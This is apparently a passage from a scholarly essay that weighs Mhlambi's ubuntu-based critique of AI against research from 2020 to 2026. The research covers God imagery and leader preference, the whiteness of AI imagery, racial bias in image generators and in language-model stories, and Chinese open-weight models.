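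The survey is good evidence against a pan-African ubuntu, but weak evidence about southern Africa, because none of the five countries is on the southern African mainland. South Africa would be a better test, but it has no finished policy. The communications minister withdrew the draft in April 2026 because its reference list contained fictitious sources (SAnews, *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, 2026). The new version is due before cabinet by March 2027 (van Rooyen, *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*, 2026).

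Neglect by governments also doesn't show that a principle is unusable. Fairness is vague too, and people made it more precise by applying it to cases. The best reply to Yilma is therefore a case in which ubuntu gives a different answer from the usual rules. Afrika Techno Policy agrees that most writers merely assert ubuntu's promise, but finds substantive work on consent and privacy. Under the usual rules, individuals control their own data and may agree to share them. On a relational view, one person's data also reveal things about others, so that person's agreement is not enough.

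Suppose the trader from Harare lets a lender read the payment messages on her phone. The messages show who belongs to her savings club and which members are behind on payments. Her permission is enough under the individual rule, but under the relational rule the lender must also get the club's agreement or collect only messages that don't identify other members. A developer can build software to do either.

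*Beyond the Algorithm* describes another example, from medicine, in which a clinical AI system accurately identifies a patient's risk and recommends an evidence-based treatment, but ignores family obligations, religious commitments and whether the patient can follow the treatment. The advice may be optimal by a narrow technical standard. Assessing it in light of ubuntu would also mean asking whether it supports understanding and shared responsibility between the patient and those giving care.

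These cases answer the charge of vagueness better than they show that ubuntu in particular is needed. Afrika Techno Policy notes that feminist ethics supports a similar view of privacy, and any good doctor would ask about the patient's family. This overlap matters little to a regulator who only wants a workable rule, but it matters more to Mhlambi, who presents ubuntu as a correction to Western thought.

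There are also limits to how far ubuntu can be made into law. Kroeze (2020), in *Once More uBuntu*, examined an attempt to turn it into legal rules and concluded that the attempt largely failed, partly because some of the proposed rules were social or moral rules that courts cannot enforce. For example, a legislature could require a lender to get the savings club's agreement, but it could hardly make the lender feel solidarity with the club.

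## Evidence and objections from 2020 to 2026

Since 2020, psychologists, media scholars and education researchers have gathered evidence on the testable parts of Mhlambi's argument, mostly without referring to him.

### Picturing God and choosing a boss

On one reading of the essay's title, Europeans' habit of picturing God as a white man gave white men authority. In *God as a White man*, Roberts, Weisman, Lane and colleagues (2020) asked whether Americans still make that connection. None of their seven studies was about AI, and their abstract does not mention Mhlambi.

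Researchers first asked 444 US Christians which face in each of 12 pairs looked more like God. The faces in each pair differed in age, race and sex. Participants tended to choose male faces, according to Stanford News' *Who people believe rules in heaven influences their beliefs about who rules* (2020). White Christians were more likely to picture God as white, and Black Christians to picture God as Black.

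Another 1,012 Christians answered the same questions, then imagined that their company was hiring a supervisor and rated 32 applicants based on their faces. The more a participant pictured God as a white man, the more suitable they thought white men were for the job. This held for Black and white participants and for men and women, even after controlling for religiosity, politics, and racist and sexist attitudes. Prejudice, as far as a questionnaire can measure it, therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole link. Quartz's *How white depictions of God reinforce racial inequality at work* reported that participants who saw God as Black were also more likely to choose a Black candidate.

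The researchers found something similar among 176 Sunday school children aged 4 to 12. Some of the children drew God, and adults who did not know the subject of the drawings rated the figures' race and sex. Children who drew God as whiter picked white faces more often when asked which people were bosses.

None of this shows whether picturing God as white leads people to prefer white bosses or the preference comes first. *The faces of God in America* (Jackson, Hester and Gray, 2018) found that American Christians picture a God who looks partly like themselves, and that liberals' God looks more African American than conservatives' God. People who already prefer white bosses may picture God as white for that reason.

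To test for cause and effect, Roberts and colleagues told participants about an invented planet, Zombot, where two kinds of creatures, Hibbles and Glerks, prayed to the planet's creator, Liakbor. They told some participants that Liakbor was a Hibble, some that it was a Glerk, and others that it was neither. According to Scientific American's *Picturing God as a White Man Is Linked to Racial Stereotypes*, those told it was a Hibble wanted Hibbles to rule, those told it was a Glerk wanted Glerks, and the rest reached no consensus. Atheists gave the same answers, and preschoolers who had never heard of God also based their choice of leader on the god's identity.

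This is about as close as a laboratory study can come to Malinowski's charter, because participants inferred who should run the world from a story about who made it. But they knew almost nothing else about Hibbles and Glerks, so the god was the obvious clue, whereas an employer choosing a real supervisor has references and an interview.

No outside team appears to have repeated the seven studies, and attempts to repeat a related finding have had mixed results. Petsko and Rosette (2023) describe experiments from 2008 in which calling someone a leader made people more likely to assume that person was white. Ubaka and colleagues repeated them in 2022 and found no such effect, perhaps because more leaders were nonwhite by then. Studies using less direct methods still find that people associate leadership with whiteness. In an experiment covered in PsyPost's *Whiteness is still associated with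 leadership in the United States, study suggests*, 253 adults looked at 300 pairs of blurry faces and chose the more leaderlike face in each. Other people rated the composite of the chosen faces as more stereotypically white than the composite for non-leaders. *The look of a leader*, a study with preregistered hypotheses, likewise found that people imagine leaders as whiter and more male than followers, although imagined Black leaders looked more Black than imagined Black followers.

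In an essay for the Henry Center, a theological institute, Terence Keel draws on Roberts and colleagues to dispute the view that racism began as an excuse for profit. Keel, who wrote *Divine Variations*, a history of Christian ideas in race science, points out that European artists were whitening Christian figures by the fourteenth century, before Portugal captured Ceuta in 1415 and began the age of European empire. If he is right, Mhlambi was wrong to say in 2022 that greed came before racism. But the dates are weaker evidence than Keel suggests, since they show only that the images were available when colonizers wanted a justification.

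### Whether people imagine AI as white

The title can also mean that white men made a machine that resembles them. Cave and Dihal made a similar argument in *The Whiteness of AI* (2020), without citing Mhlambi. They surveyed humanoid robots, voice assistants, stock images, film and television, and concluded that most of the machines are white in color, apparent ethnicity, or both.

Cave and Dihal argue that AI is portrayed as white because Western culture has long associated white people with intelligence, professionalism and power, and credits AI with the same traits. Colonizers judged other peoples too unintelligent to govern themselves. Universities kept people of color out of law and medicine, the kind of work that people now expect AI to do. And white audiences, on this account, cannot imagine being conquered by beings they consider inferior, so the machine that tries to conquer them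 in *The Terminator* looks like Arnold Schwarzenegger. Cave and Dihal think it is not enough to say that white designers treat white as the default, because the same industries have often made their aliens nonwhite. *Flash Gordon*, for example, gave the planet Mongo an East Asian-looking tyrant, Ming the Merciless.

Cave and Dihal come closest to Mhlambi's 2020 paper on rationality when they write about intelligence. They argue that the West has treated white people's reasoning as universal and everyone else's as partial, limited by body and culture. An institution that reasoned this way would take a Black expert to be speaking for Black people and a white expert to be speaking for everyone. Cave and Dihal also think that images of white machines may influence whom employers consider fit to work on AI, but say this needs further investigation.

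Sean Welsh attacked Cave and Dihal's evidence in *The White of the AI*, published in the online magazine Quillette in 2021. He counted 39 images: 35 from two Google searches, two book covers, one robot and one actress. Among the 17 results for "artificial intelligence", he found only two recognizably white bodies, both plastic. The 18 results for "artificial intelligence robot" showed fewer than ten different robots. He argued that plastic is naturally white and that a white robot evokes race little more than a white bathtub does. He also accused Cave and Dihal of leaving out nonwhite machines, including the Black characters in *Westworld* and the robots that Hiroshi Ishiguro built to look like himself.

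Welsh is right that two searches on a single day can't show how common white robots are. But his count of 39 includes only the pictures that Cave and Dihal printed. They also discuss several experiments and films from *Metropolis* to *Her*, and they do mention *Westworld* as a recent exception. Welsh's point about Ishiguro is stronger, because a passage that Cave and Dihal quote describes most humanlike robots as "Asian or Caucasian".

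One of those experiments partly answers the bathtub comparison. Bartneck and colleagues (2018) tinted pictures of a robot to match the skin of white and Black people, then asked participants what race it was. Between 53 and 70 percent chose the race that matched the tint, while 7 to 20 percent chose "does not apply". So people do assign a race to a robot with skin-colored plastic, but the experiment does not show that they see plain white plastic as a race. A participant in the community sessions for *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025) did ask why robots were always white and whether the design followed "white or western norms".

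*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) provides a much larger sample of pictures of people. It tested two image generators, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5, and classified over 96 percent of the people in the results as white. GPT Image almost never produced anyone with the three darkest of the six skin types that dermatologists use. These results meet Welsh's demand for more data, but they support a different claim, that white is the default for a human being. Cave and Dihal found that claim insufficient to explain why AI is portrayed as white.

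Park (2021), in *More than Skin Deep*, agreed with Cave and Dihal about whiteness but thought they had neglected gender. In her view, designers mostly copy idealized daughters, wives and secretaries rather than themselves. She saw 14 of the 18 robots in the second Google search as male and deep in solitary thought, while the assistants that companies sell, such as Alexa and Cortana, have patient female voices. "The image of white men" therefore fits AI as illustrators imagine it better than AI as companies market it. Park also noted that some white machines in films are childlike or failing, so whiteness doesn't always stand for intelligence.

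Cave and Dihal answered in *Race and AI* that such variety is itself a privilege. They argued that white people and white-looking machines can play almost any role, while people of color get a few stereotyped ones. *Stereotypically Yours* (2026) offers something like a test of this idea, measuring aggression and submissiveness in AI companions (chatbots with a personality) that had been given racial identities. The white characters varied most, and the most consistent stereotype was the submissive Asian character. Other stereotypes differed from model to model.

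### Stories written by language models

In *Insidious by Design* (2026), McKenna and Tshuma, who both work at South African universities, examine the assumptions about race, gender and African knowledge that language models reproduce. They draw on Mhlambi's 2020 paper and his 2023 article with Tiribelli, but do not cite the 2019 essay.

Between September 2025 and February 2026 they gave the same prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot, mostly in the free versions. They requested one story about a named person getting out of bed and another about the same person collecting a matric certificate, the South African school-leaving qualification. They used 12 names that suggested different races and sexes, which produced 96 stories. They also asked each chatbot four questions about economic development, for a total of 112 outputs.

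Characters with Black African names tended to live in townships or on the edge of a city, with little money and reliant on their families' sacrifices, while those with Afrikaner names had plans. For example, ChatGPT's character Mthokozisi Sithole whispers an affirmation to himself in isiZulu and keeps a notebook of goals that seem "impossibly big", while its character Schalk sets out a timetable that ends with him joining the engineering society. Female characters had rich inner lives, while male characters had careers. The fathers of Black male characters were often dead or missing.

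The stories about Mthokozisi and Schalk appear to come from different prompts, which weakens the contrast between them. Mthokozisi is straightening his sheets, which suggests the prompt about getting out of bed, whereas Schalk is celebrating his results. A boy who has just finished school has more reason to plan the next year, whatever his name. McKenna and Tshuma had both stories for every name, so they could have compared stories from the same prompt. They report that the pattern was consistent but do not count how often it occurred. All three Afrikaner names are also male, so comparing Schalk with a woman such as Nompilo Tshuma cannot separate the effect of race from that of sex.

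Chance and context can also affect the stories. When McKenna entered her own name into ChatGPT without logging in, the character lived in an apartment overlooking Central Park. When she logged in, the character became a higher education researcher in Makhanda, as McKenna is. With so few stories for each name and model, it is hard to tell a lasting tendency from one day's output. McKenna and Tshuma call their findings "analytically suggestive rather than definitive", which seems right.

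McKenna and Tshuma's use of ubuntu also complicates their argument, because a character who lives for her family might fit Mhlambi's idea of a person as someone who becomes one through others. They reply that the models portray African family life from an individualist perspective, which makes it seem either deficient or charming. That may be true, but if a model had given Mthokozisi the same timetable as Schalk, a critic could have said the story imposed Western individualism on him. To test the claim, researchers would need to specify beforehand what a story faithful to ubuntu looks like.

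The answers about development are more relevant to Mhlambi's question of whose expertise counts. When asked how the "developed" and "underdeveloped" worlds differ, none of the four models mentioned Walter Rodney's theory that colonial extraction produced underdevelopment, or thinkers such as Frantz Fanon and Samir Amin. Only one of the 16 answers about development, from Claude, mentioned Dambisa Moyo's criticism of aid. McKenna and Tshuma acknowledge that the models can write about African thinkers when asked, but a student has to know the thinkers' names to ask about them.

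McKenna and Tshuma trace these gaps mainly to training text that comes largely from the Global North. If they are right, hiring more African engineers would not close the gaps unless those engineers could also change the training text.

### Chinese AI and the phrase "white men"

Welsh also objected that AI is not a white field. He pointed to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who comes from India, and to a 2021 conference on fairness in AI where the most common surname among authors was Singh. He also appealed to workforce numbers from India and China but didn't give any. The surname is weak evidence. If five of 100 authors were called Singh and the other 95 had 95 different European surnames, Singh would still be the most common. A conference on fairness may also attract different people from those who run AI companies.

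The 2019 counts of Stanford faculty and technology company staff are too old and too American to settle the matter. Better figures would also have to separate programmers, managers and owners, because a laboratory could employ mostly Chinese and Indian researchers and still be controlled by a few white investors.

Chinese companies are a harder case for the title, because their owners and managers are not white either. As of December 2026, Chinese firms make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The strongest models overall are still American, so white men have lost little of their influence, but "white men" no longer describes everyone who holds power over AI.

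Mhlambi's defenders can reply that control may stay concentrated even if different people hold it. Suppose the bank in Harare builds its loan software on a Chinese model. Even if no white man takes part at any stage, the market trader still has no say in what counts as a good risk. Open weights help the bank, which can retrain the model on local records without asking the maker's permission. African developers could do the same for their own languages. But they depend on a company abroad, which could decide not to release its next model.

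Park makes a similar argument about films. In her view, having a Black actor, James Earl Jones, voice Darth Vader did nothing to change the imperial story of *Star Wars*. Keel goes further and uses "white subject" for habits of mind and action that nonwhite people can also adopt. This would make Mhlambi's title easier to defend, but if Chinese executives can count as white, no change in who runs AI could prove the title wrong. It seems better to give up the phrase and keep the complaint about power, which also fits Mhlambi's later emphasis on who profits.

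Dropping the phrase doesn't settle whether the makers' background affects what a model writes. McKenna and Tshuma tested no Chinese models. If someone ran their prompts on several Chinese models, and these also wrote that Mthokozisi woke up in a township while Schalk planned his degree, the training text would be a more likely cause of the difference than the engineers' race.
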